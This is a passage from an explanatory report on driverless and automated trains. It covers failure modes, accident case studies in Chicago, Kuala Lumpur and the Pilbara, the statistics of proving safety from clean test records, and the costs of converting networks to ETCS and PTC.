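The danger depends on which equipment has failed.

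| What has failed | What still protects the train | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic driving only | Train protection brakes it if it goes too fast or too far, and holds other trains back | Driving, station stops and doors |
| Onboard train protection | Track circuits still detect the train, so signals hold other trains back | Obeying signals and speed limits |
| Onboard equipment, on a line that locates trains only by their radio reports | A backup zone around the train's last known position, if the system has one | Knowing where the train is, which way it is going and when others may move |

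Washington's trains ran in the first of these conditions for 15 years. The last is much more dangerous, so railways usually keep other trains away and have the driver go slowly enough to stop for anything visible ahead.

That works for stationary obstacles but not for an oncoming train. With the braking rate and one-second delay from the Dutch trial, a train at 18 km/h takes 5.5 seconds and about 16 m to stop. In that time, a train coming the other way at 40 km/h covers 62 m. The driver would have to see it 78 m away just to stop before the impact, and the other train would still hit if it didn't brake.

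Staff can also switch protection off. On 9 January 1976, a Chicago Transit Authority train ran into the back of another at Madison Street station. The collision injured 381 passengers, one of whom died. Parts of the Chicago system had automatic train control, with a bypass so that staff could move a train when the equipment failed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1976) warned that staff had used the bypass on trains carrying passengers, which left safety entirely to the driver.

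Emptying a faulty train at a station is only safe if something reliable holds back the train behind. The day after the collision, the operator told staff that if a train's equipment failed during a trip, they should empty the train at the next station. The NTSB pointed out that this would keep the train at the platform longer, which could lead to a similar collision. It still advised eight other transit operators to take such trains out of service immediately, and to make sure they could warn other trains. In 2017, controllers in Singapore emptied a faulty train at Joo Koon station, and the train behind hit it.

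A failure in a single component can be dangerous too. In April 2025 a driverless Sydney train left Chatswood station with a door open and reached 99 km/h before it stopped in a tunnel. ONRSR examined the interlock between the doors and the motors, the procedure for isolating a faulty door, and staff training. On many trains, isolating a door removes it from the check that all doors are closed, so the train can move, but staff have to make sure the door is shut.

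### Bainbridge's argument about automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the equipment and take over when it fails. But people find it hard to keep watching something that almost never goes wrong, and their skills fade without practice. An operator who has not been in control also has to work out what is happening before acting, often with little time.

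Operators also tend to be left with the faults that the designers could not handle. Bainbridge therefore concluded that operators of automated systems may need more skill than before, and that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

Automation can still make a railway safer overall. Suppose a driver works 1,500 hours a year and the equipment fails once every 100 hours, so the driver takes over 15 times. If the equipment became ten times as reliable, the driver would take over only once or twice. The driver would then make fewer mistakes a year, unless they became more than ten times as likely to make one during each takeover. But the operator would have to plan for the driver to handle each takeover less well.

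Later railway research supports Bainbridge most clearly on attention. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies for *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* and found that drivers supervising automatic trains reported more fatigue and performed worse during long periods of monitoring. They also cite incidents on the London Underground in 2018 and the Bucharest metro in 2019 that earlier researchers linked to boredom. Much of what they say about lost skills is a forecast. They expect drivers to lose some of their route knowledge and feel for controlling speed. They also warn that if few trains can drive themselves, drivers trained to supervise automation may get too little practice doing so.

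#### What the European study measured

Dressler and colleagues also report on the Dutch simulator trial described earlier, in which controllers' workload rose and trust in automation fell. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale, first with manually driven trains and then with automatic ones.

| Role | Delays: manual | Delays: automatic | Disruption: manual | Disruption: automatic |
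|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Drivers' workload barely changed, although the figure for automatic driving with delays comes from only three drivers. The increase in controllers' workload was statistically significant with delays but not with the disruption, a police operation at Schiphol combined with a points failure. Participants repeated the same scenarios with automatic trains and said the repetition made them easier. This should have lowered the later ratings, which makes the increase for controllers more convincing, though simulator faults may have contributed to it.

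The trial could not test Bainbridge's main concern, because the simulator could not reproduce an emergency in which a driver had to take over. Technical problems also interrupted some sessions, so the researchers did not analyse the drivers' performance. Each driver spent about an hour with the automatic train, far too short a time for skills to fade. All were test drivers who had used similar equipment before.

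The drivers did identify one practical difficulty with taking over, which was that their display did not show when the system would brake. If the train doesn't brake when a driver expects it to, the driver has to decide whether the system has failed or will just brake later than a person would. Some drivers wanted the display to show what the system was about to do, partly because they would still be responsible for the train and others might blame them for the system's errors.

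### Two mistakes in Kuala Lumpur

Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers. Each has two onboard computers that communicate with the control room, so one can take over if the other fails. At 6:26 pm on 24 May 2021, one of Train 40's computers failed. Staff emptied the train at the next station and sent it to the depot under automatic control, using the remaining computer.

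That computer failed at 8:13 pm, according to *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021). As its designers intended, the train stopped where it was, in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. The two failures were an hour and 47 minutes apart. The transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, called the double failure a coincidence, but the first failure had left the train without a backup, so one more fault was enough to strand it.

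The depot was to the south. The control room told a driver to take Train 40 south by hand, past Kampung Baru, to Dang Wangi station, where it could return to automatic operation. Controllers kept the track clear for Train 40 with a manual route reservation, which held Train 81, a driverless train with 213 passengers, behind it at KLCC.

The driver took Train 40 north instead, back towards KLCC. The control room held Train 81 for about ten minutes, then lifted the reservation and let Train 81 leave automatically. The trains collided in the tunnel. Mohsen reports that 64 passengers went to hospital, six of them into intensive care.

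#### From driver negligence to a shared failure

The next day Wee blamed the collision on the driver's negligence, according to MalaysiaNow's *LRT collision caused by train driver's negligence, says Wee* (2021). But he also said Train 81 had left because of information that Train 40 was on its way to Dang Wangi. That information was wrong, so his first statement already contained evidence of a second mistake.

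The investigation committee's findings, published on 10 June, gave that mistake much more weight. The driver should have reported the numbers of the track sections he passed, which would have shown his location and direction. He did not, and the controllers did not ask for them. They then released Train 81 without confirming that Train 40 had returned to automatic operation. According to MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister*, Wee now said that the driver had acted unintentionally and had too little information about his location. He added that tunnel conditions might have kept the driver from identifying the section numbers.

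In both accounts the driver went the wrong way, but the timing differs slightly. Wee first said that Train 40 was still running automatically at 8:21 pm and that Train 81 left at 8:24. The ten-minute hold that Malay Mail reported is too long to fit between those times, but it is consistent with the committee's time of 8:13.

The committee's explanation is more convincing because the early release was dangerous whichever way Train 40 went. If it had gone south, Train 81 would have been following a slow train that the control room could not locate. If Train 81 had stayed at KLCC, Train 40 would still have been heading towards it, but towards a stationary train at a platform rather than an oncoming one in a tunnel.

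The committee made 23 recommendations. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) lists several, including two drivers for trains driven manually, better tools for working in dark tunnels and audits of the track markers. By September the operator was assigning two drivers to every train driven manually in tunnels, one of them to check safety and procedure, according to Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021).

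A second driver can catch a missed radio call, but two people who can't read the track markers may both get their direction wrong. Improving the equipment that detects failed trains remotely would help more, because controllers could then check a driver's position themselves. The committee made this a long-term recommendation, meaning it would take more than six months.

### The AutoHaul collision of May 2024

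Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, one of Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains ran into stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha. The company said the collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, and that nobody was nearby or hurt (MacNamara, 2024, *Autonomous train derailment under investigation*).

Public accounts differ on which train caused the collision. The regulator, ONRSR, first said that a recovery train had reportedly hit the disabled train. The workers' union says that a second loaded train, with nobody aboard, hit the disabled one from behind while the recovery locomotives were still waiting for permission to approach. Rio Tinto's statement that an autonomous train hit the wagons fits the union's version better, since a driver was in charge of the recovery locomotives.

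#### The union's account

The fullest account is the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), which draws on reports from its members. The union is critical of how Rio Tinto introduced automation, so its explanation needs independent confirmation.

According to the union, the disabled train had pulled apart on a hill at 8:05 pm because AutoHaul applied too much power. A driver took the front part away, leaving 222 loaded wagons on the line. To fetch them, the recovery locomotives needed an "on-site override", a command that lets a train approach a disabled one. The driver then has to speak to the worker in charge on the ground and stop short of the wagons.

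The union believes that controllers sent this command to the loaded train approaching from the south. Nobody was aboard to notice the mistake or stop short. If this is right, the command relaxed a protection on the assumption that a driver would take its place. A supervisor had to approve the command, but that check would not help if the controller and supervisor both picked the wrong train. The system would be safer if it rejected the command for any train without a driver.

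According to the union, Rio Tinto had introduced the override after an earlier collision at Marandoo to prevent accidents during recovery. The company suspended the procedure after the May collision, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). The union calls this a tacit admission, but a cautious company might suspend a procedure during an investigation whatever the cause. Rio Tinto said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe.

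The union also says six workers were on or beside the disabled train, at the opposite end from the impact. A train of 222 ore wagons is roughly 2 km long, which may partly explain why the company said nobody was nearby. The workers heard a mayday call warning of a possible collision at about 12:10 am, around 13 minutes before the union says the trains collided. If those times are right, an important question is why nobody stopped the approaching train.

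#### What is not public

No official finding on the cause appears to be public. ONRSR said at first that it was looking at how the signalling had operated and whether staff had followed it, but the investigation pages of its 2024–25 annual report give no finding on the collision. In the year to June 2024, ONRSR recorded five collisions on running lines across the railways it regulates, with no deaths or serious injuries. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the national accident investigator, did not investigate, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

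It is therefore unclear which command the controllers sent, why the signalling let the train through, and what they did after the mayday call. After the 2009 Washington collision, the NTSB published enough detail for other metros to check their own track circuits, but railways considering driverless trains have no comparable account of the AutoHaul collision.

### Attendants and remote drivers

One response to Bainbridge's argument is to give the person on board a simpler job. In Japan's GoA2.5, a cab attendant can stop the train but does not drive it, and stopping takes much less practice than driving. But the attendant still has to watch the track for long periods when nothing happens, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. And if the train cannot restart automatically, a qualified driver presumably has to reach it.

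Having someone aboard also matters to passengers. In a survey of 519 Europeans by Dressler and colleagues, 47% preferred trains with an attendant but no driver, 36% preferred automatic trains with a driver, and only 7% preferred trains without staff. Earlier studies suggest that passengers worry about having nobody to help them in an emergency.

Remote driving could deal with the lack of practice by dividing takeovers among fewer drivers. In an invented example with 330 takeovers a year, 300 onboard drivers would each handle about one, while five remote drivers would each handle 66, enough to make the task familiar. But a remote driver still has to work out what has happened, and can't hear or feel the train as someone on board can.

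The Dutch trial included a remote driver in Utrecht. Braakman and colleagues report that the remote driver could stop the train, switch it to remote driving and continue the journey. This also worked after the train had stopped itself because it no longer met the conditions for automatic running.

However, when the train had trouble finding its position or could not restart automatically after the intermediate station, the safety driver on board drove it manually. The trial showed that a remote driver can take over when the radio link and controls are working. It left out degraded modes, so it did not show that remote driving can replace someone on board when the link or controls fail.

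In Kuala Lumpur, the computers that failed were also the train's link to the control room. Remote driving would have helped only if the cameras, radio and controls could work without them. If a network-wide fault stopped 40 trains, and four remote drivers needed ten minutes to move each one, the last passengers would wait an hour and a half before their train moved. On a passenger railway, some staff would still need to be on the trains or close enough to reach them quickly.

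## How much a safety record proves about a new setting

Companies that test driverless trains usually report how far the trains have run without an accident. A long accident-free record rules out high failure rates, and simple arithmetic gives the highest rate that is still plausible. But that estimate holds only for the conditions in which the trains ran, and a small change in those conditions can make the record much weaker evidence of safety.

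### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has the same probability of failure, *p*, in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

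p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for a thousand trials. The system may be much better than that, or even perfect, but the record can't show it. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

The rule also works for distance if failures are rare. The Dutch trial covered 392 km. Even if the train had no dangerous failures over that distance, the trial would show only that the rate of such failures was below about one per 131 km. Three million km without a failure would show a rate below about one per million km. Both bounds apply only to conditions like those of the runs, which in the Dutch trial were daylight and mostly dry weather.

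*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions behind such tests in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. The tests must be independent and contain each kind of situation as often as it occurs in service, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect failures. Real tests often don't meet these assumptions. In Washington, a crew watched a track circuit fail to detect a train and didn't notice, so they would have counted zero failures.

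Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose 10,000 trials consist of 100 days with 100 nearly identical runs a day. If something that lasts all day, such as fog, determines whether the train fails, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

The system must also stay the same. If engineers change the software after 9,000 clean trials, only the 1,000 trials since then count directly, unless there is a good argument that the change did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be than the old one.

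### When the mix of situations changes

Suppose a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, and only 10 of them involve a rare situation, such as a person on the track at dusk. The overall bound is 0.03%. For the rare situation alone, *n* is 10, which is too small for the approximation, so the bound has to come from the exact formula:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A system that mishandled a quarter of the people it encountered at dusk would still have had more than a 5% chance of producing this clean record.

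Now suppose the operator moves the system to a line where the rare situation makes up 5% of cases instead of 0.1%. Combining the bounds for the two kinds of situation gives

0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × 0.03% ≈ 1.3%

That is more than 40 times the original bound, although the system is the same and has never failed.

When two bounds are added, the confidence that both are right may be only 90%, because each has up to a 5% chance of being too low. Bishop and Povyakalo avoid this by calculating one bound for the whole system. Among the combinations of failure rates that would have had at least a 5% chance of producing the clean record, they find the one that would be worst in the new setting. In this example, that combination has all the failures in the rare situation. The bound is then 0.05 × 26%, still about 1.3%, but with 95% confidence.

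They also give a shortcut, which is to find the situation whose share of cases grows most and divide the number of trials by that growth. Here the rare situation becomes 50 times as common, so the 10,000 trials count as only 200, and the bound is 1.5%. The shortcut slightly overstates the risk, so it errs on the safe side.

The most efficient remedy is to test the rare situation deliberately. Another 490 failure-free trials of it would bring the bound in the new setting back to 0.03%. The old setting would take about 500,000 trials to produce 500 such cases. In Bishop and Povyakalo's own example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them of the rarest kind. If that kind grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of cases, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4%. If the system had also passed 300 extra tests of that kind, the bound would rise only to about 0.2%.

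In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict how reliable software would be in another, because they had no way to measure how demanding an environment was. Bishop and Povyakalo solve part of that problem with a method that works if engineers can list the kinds of situation, estimate how common each will be, and assume that the system handles each kind equally well in both environments. The last assumption is the weakest for railways, since people on an open line are often harder to detect than track workers on a closed one.

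Other researchers have built the same idea into test planning. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) re-weights existing test results by how often each kind of situation is expected to occur in the intended operating conditions. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) updates the estimated risk when monitoring shows that the mix of situations has changed, so engineers know how much more testing they need.

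Re-weighting the record can't help with a situation that never came up in it. With no trials, the upper bound on the failure rate in that situation is 100%. If the situation makes up 1% of cases in the new setting, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is at least 1%, however long the record is.

### Failure rates too low to test

Even if nothing changes, testing can't confirm very low failure rates in a reasonable time. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that a safety-critical processor for urban trains fail less than once in 10¹² hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three trillion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would need about 340,000 years.

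Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an observer with no useful prior belief, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has this chance of running for another *s* hours:

t / (t + s)

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first see a billion such hours. A strong prior belief shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. In their example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in the million from the start.

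Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different route in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With ten copies running, testers would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years.

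Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how software improves as they remove faults. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but just finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

Self-driving cars have a less extreme safety level to prove because human drivers have far more accidents than aircraft. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Real cars will have some fatal accidents, and measuring that death rate to within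 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles may be enough to test for those.

These numbers depend on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) answers an email exchange in which the software researcher Derek Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly". Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replies that the calculation is meant for deciding whether to allow mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars could provide the evidence only after regulators had let it onto the roads.

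Strigini is right about approval, and Jones is right that evidence builds up quickly once a system is in wide use. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises some of RAND's larger estimates for relying on the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The figure of 275 million miles comes from the exact formula, so this objection does not affect it. Strigini concedes that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too strong.

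### Other evidence and what it assumes

Railways and car makers rely on evidence from how engineers designed the system as well as on test distance. Each kind of evidence depends on its own assumptions about the new setting.

#### Structure

Engineers can test the parts of a system and calculate how reliable the whole should be. If three separately written programs vote on each decision, two must be wrong at once for the system to fail. But the calculation depends on how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often, a year of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no such failures.

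In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. The freight-train proposal with six camera channels has the same weakness, and shared failures would be more common on a new line with more hard cases.

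It is better to design a system so that its safety depends less on complicated software. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, designers had to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection. Train protection systems back up driving software in the same way, but the safety argument applies to a new line only if the protection covers that line's hazards, including pedestrians.

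#### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that never come up in testing. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems from the start so that proofs are manageable. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so it holds in a new setting only if that description is accurate there. At Joo Koon, the software had no rule for a set of points that always registered as moving. A proof based on a description that left out this possibility would not have revealed the problem.

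Proof works best when engineers can state the goal exactly, such as never passing the end of a movement authority. They have no comparably exact definition of a person in a camera image. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a group that included engineers from the French railway SNCF, note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a learned component's behavior depends largely on data, whereas ordinary software's behavior depends on its instructions. Checking a learned component's instructions therefore leaves much of the risk unexamined.

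#### Simulation

Computers can run far more trials than a railway can. By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation makes much longer tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that judges the results can recognise every failure.

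Simulation worked well for the emergency shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system responded correctly to 5,000 simulated emergencies, which supports a claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. Conditions were unusually favourable because engineers could list the kinds of emergency, the correct response was nearly always to shut down, and the system restarted from the same state each time. A simulation of an open railway would need realistic trespassers, weather and animals in the right proportions, and it would still leave out the obstacles that nobody anticipated.

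#### Conservative Bayesian methods

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines road tests with earlier evidence without requiring a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and the method then uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. Showing that the car is as safe as human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death if the assessor starts with 90% confidence and 476 million with only 10%, compared with RAND's 275 million.

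Zhao and colleagues also consider moving the car to another city. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death. The distance it must then drive in City B depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous for the car than A.

| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous | Miles without a death needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
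| 80% | About 170 million |
| 10% or less | No distance is enough |

At 80%, City B needs more miles than City A did, because the assessor's 90% confidence was about City A and only partly carries over. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in City A increase the distance needed in City B, because an extremely good record makes it more likely that City A is easy.

Few assessors could be even 10% confident that an open railway line is no more dangerous than a closed one, so this version of the method would give the closed-line record no weight. An assessor could instead assume that the open line is at most, say, 1,000 times as dangerous, but would need evidence for that limit.

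Related work relaxes other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) accounts for doubt about whether tests are independent when calculating the bound. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers records that contain failures. Assessors who don't know which kinds of failure occurred have to assume the least favourable combination, which is a good reason to record incidents in detail.

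#### Staged exposure

An operator can also start with a few trains in easy conditions and expand gradually, which limits how far each decision goes beyond the evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run a given distance without a failure has about a 91% chance of running another 10% of that distance without one, but only a 9% chance of running another ten times that distance.

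Expanding in stages works only if each stage resembles the next and the early failures are tolerable. Adding trains to the same line meets the first condition much better than moving from a fenced line to one with level crossings, which changes the mix of situations all at once.

Some researchers would accept more risk early on because people also die while deployment is delayed. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that self-driving cars would save 1.1 million lives by 2070 if they went on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than human drivers, and became about 90% safer by 2035. The argument is weaker for railways, because a train often can't stop in time whoever is driving.

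### "Proven in use" claims on railways

A company seeking approval for a railway system can argue that the system is "proven in use", meaning it has already run safely elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues note that both IEC 61508 and EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling, include such arguments.

Under European Union Regulation 402/2013, a company assessing a change to a railway can compare its system with an existing one that has an acceptable safety record. The two systems must have similar functions and connections to other equipment, and run in similar operating and environmental conditions. Where they differ, the company must show in another way that the new system is at least as safe.

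By these criteria, AutoHaul's record would be useful evidence for another desert ore railway with the same equipment, but much weaker evidence for a passenger line. EN 50129 also separates the safety case for a product from the one for each installation, so a good record on other metros would not have covered the new link at Joo Koon.

The regulation does not specify how much similarity is enough, so assessors have to judge. Bishop and Povyakalo's method could make that judgement more precise by comparing how often each kind of situation occurs on the two lines. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that because no system is dependable under all conditions, any claim of dependability has to be explicit. For a train, that means stating at least the speeds, weather, crossings and traffic that the record covers.

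Even a perfectly matched record can't on its own support the strictest claims. Safety integrity level 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so under the 3/n rule, demonstrating it takes 300 million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at this level but also acknowledges that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

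Approval therefore also depends on how engineers developed the system. The standards recommend stricter methods at each higher level, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on how much reliability to infer from the use of those methods. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, and finds that most standards contain little or nothing about autonomy.

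"Proven in use" claims are even harder to support for learned obstacle detection. Retraining a neural network can change how it responds to images it previously handled correctly, so the old version's safety record doesn't directly apply to the new one. A developer that retrains the network after every missed obstacle may improve it each time, but no single version will build up a long record.

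## Whether cost, labour and law explain the delay better

Obstacles, mixed operation, breakdowns and limited safety records are technical reasons for keeping a driver on a mainline train. The rival explanation is that railways could have automated long ago but had little to gain, and that unions and regulators stood in the way. If so, the delay is weak evidence about how hard open conditions are for machines.

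In a 2018 essay for the magazine Undark, the computer scientist Jesse Dunietz argued that "social and economic pressures", more than technology, kept people in most train cabs. Experiments with automated subways and freight trains go back to 1962, and a driverless shuttle ran at Dallas–Fort Worth airport from 1974 to 2005. But removing the crew saved little money, unions defended the jobs, companies feared taking all the blame for accidents, and regulators favoured crews.

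Metros are even better evidence for this view. Openness can't explain why most of them still have staff on the trains, because they run on separate track.

But Dunietz also acknowledges the technical problems. The essay says that open track is less predictable than a tunnel or viaduct, and that drivers who know a route can notice small problems early, such as an unusual sparkle ahead.

### What removing a driver saves

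Dale Lewis, a former strategy director at the freight railway CSX, told Dunietz that a freight train can carry up to 300 truckloads across the United States with seven two-person crews. Moving the same freight by road would take at least 300 drivers instead of 14 crew members, so taking the last two people off the train saves very little per truckload.

SNCF, the French national railway, made a similar comparison in March 2016, reported in Rail Engineer. The table's last column is an added calculation that assumes every driver costs €50 an hour.

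| Vehicle | Largest load per driver | Driver's cost per hour of travel |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger train | 1,268 passengers | €0.04 per passenger |
| Coach | 74 passengers | €0.68 per passenger |
| Shared car | 4 passengers | €12.50 per passenger |
| Freight train | 3,000 tonnes | €0.02 per tonne |
| Lorry | 25 tonnes | €2.00 per tonne |

Assuming full trains understates the driver's cost per passenger. On a rural service with 20 passengers, the driver would cost €2.50 per passenger. Removing drivers therefore saves the most per passenger on quiet lines, but these lines also have the fewest trains over which to spread the cost of new equipment.

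Dunietz treats Rio Tinto as an exception because changing drivers in the outback was so expensive. Automation ended about 1.5 million km of road travel by train crews each year, according to *Migration Strategy Research Report* (Solera Jimenez, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a European study of how railways could introduce automatic trains. But even there the savings were not obviously worth the cost, since two neighbouring mining companies had no plans to do the same.

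### Converting whole networks

Railways usually have to convert a whole line and its trains before they see much benefit. Rail Engineer puts the average renewal rate for rail infrastructure at 2–3% a year. At that rate, replacing everything takes 33 to 50 years. The equipment lasts only 20 to 30 years, so the first parts would wear out before the last were converted.

The large rollouts of ETCS in Europe and positive train control (PTC) in the United States show how slow and expensive this can be, although both install train protection rather than automatic driving. PTC stops trains from colliding, speeding or entering work zones without permission.

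| | ETCS | PTC |
|---|---|---|
| First legal duty | 1996, for high-speed lines | 2008 |
| Deadline | 2030 for the core network, 2050 for the wider one | 2015, later 2018 or 2020 |
| Coverage | 12,400 km, about 10% of the wider network, at the end of 2024 | All 57,536 required miles (about 92,600 km) by December 2020 |
| Estimated cost | Up to €190 billion by 2050 | About $14 billion |
| Cost per km (calculated) | About €1.5 million | About $145,000 |

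The ETCS estimate comes from the European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017), which extrapolated from Danish and Dutch costs. The PTC estimate comes from the American regulator and is reported in *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a briefing for Congress. The ETCS estimate includes related work on the track as well as the trains, so the two costs per kilometre are not directly comparable.

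ETCS is far behind schedule. European countries were supposed to have it on 10,000 km of their main corridors by the end of 2015, but had equipped only about 4,100 km a year later. By the end of 2024, 8,730 vehicles, or 19% of the fleet, had ETCS, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026). Railway Pro's *ERTMS deployment in EU Member States remains very slow* reports that current plans would meet only about half of the 2030 target for the core network. A speaker at the agency's conference called the deadline "unachievable" in slides (*ERTMS Conference 2026 presentation*, 2026).

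PTC also missed its original deadline, but American railways finished it 12 years after Congress required it. Their task was smaller and their obligation clearer than in Europe. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reports that 41 railways had to comply and that federal grants and loans came to about $3.4 billion. In Europe, the auditors found poorly coordinated deadlines and no date for switching off the old national systems. The European Commission began to assess the cost only in 2015, nearly two decades after the first legal duty. Politics and money affect how quickly railways modernise.

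Cost, labour and law don't fully explain why drivers remain. Since 2020, positive train control (PTC), a modern train protection system, has operated on every American railway line required to have it, yet people still drive the trains. Unions and regulators are one possible reason. Another is that PTC was not designed to detect a person or a car on the track.

The Czech Republic is a better test because its railways had already automated much of the driving. By 2016, AŽD's automatic driving equipment had been in everyday use for more than 25 years, according to Rail Engineer. It was available on a quarter of the network, which carried just over 70% of the traffic, and about a tenth of the fleet could use it. Drivers still had to watch the track and handle breakdowns, and the law required them. Automatic driving was already in use, so neither its cost nor a lack of technology was keeping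 drivers on the trains.

#### Whether conversion pays

Driving a train for 5,000 hours a year costs €250,000 at €50 an hour. Fitting ETCS to an existing vehicle cost about €900,000 in 2022, up from €450,000 in 2018, according to Solera Jimenez and colleagues. If fitting ETCS were the only expense, removing the driver would pay it back in less than four years.

The track costs much more. Suppose ten trains run on a 100 km line and conversion costs €1.5 million per kilometre, including the trains, or €150 million in total. Removing every driver would save €2.5 million a year, so the investment would take 60 years to pay back. The railway would also need to buy obstacle detection.

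Automation is not the only reason for that cost, since railways also buy ETCS to replace old signals and run more trains. On the busy Swiss line between Mattstetten and Rothrist, ETCS allowed trains to run 110 seconds apart and at up to 200 km/h. It also helped to cut the journey between Zurich and Bern from 70 minutes to less than an hour. But railways can get these benefits while keeping their drivers.

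### Where openness raises the cost

The economic explanation overlaps with the technical one, because openness makes automation more expensive. An open line carries other companies' trains, so the company that pays for new equipment may not be the one that benefits. Solera Jimenez and colleagues describe a version of ETCS that needs fewer trackside detectors. It would save the track manager money, but train operators would have to pay for extra onboard equipment.

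Partial conversion can leave expensive equipment idle. The auditors found that Polish operators had bought trains with ETCS but could use it on only 218 km of the country's 3,763 km of core corridors. Railway Pro's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU* puts approval at 20–30% of the cost of fitting ETCS, or roughly €180,000 to €270,000 per vehicle at the 2022 price. EIM's *Cost of Non Standardisation* (2026), a paper from an association of European track managers, reports that suppliers also tend to tailor their products to each contract, which makes designs harder to reuse.

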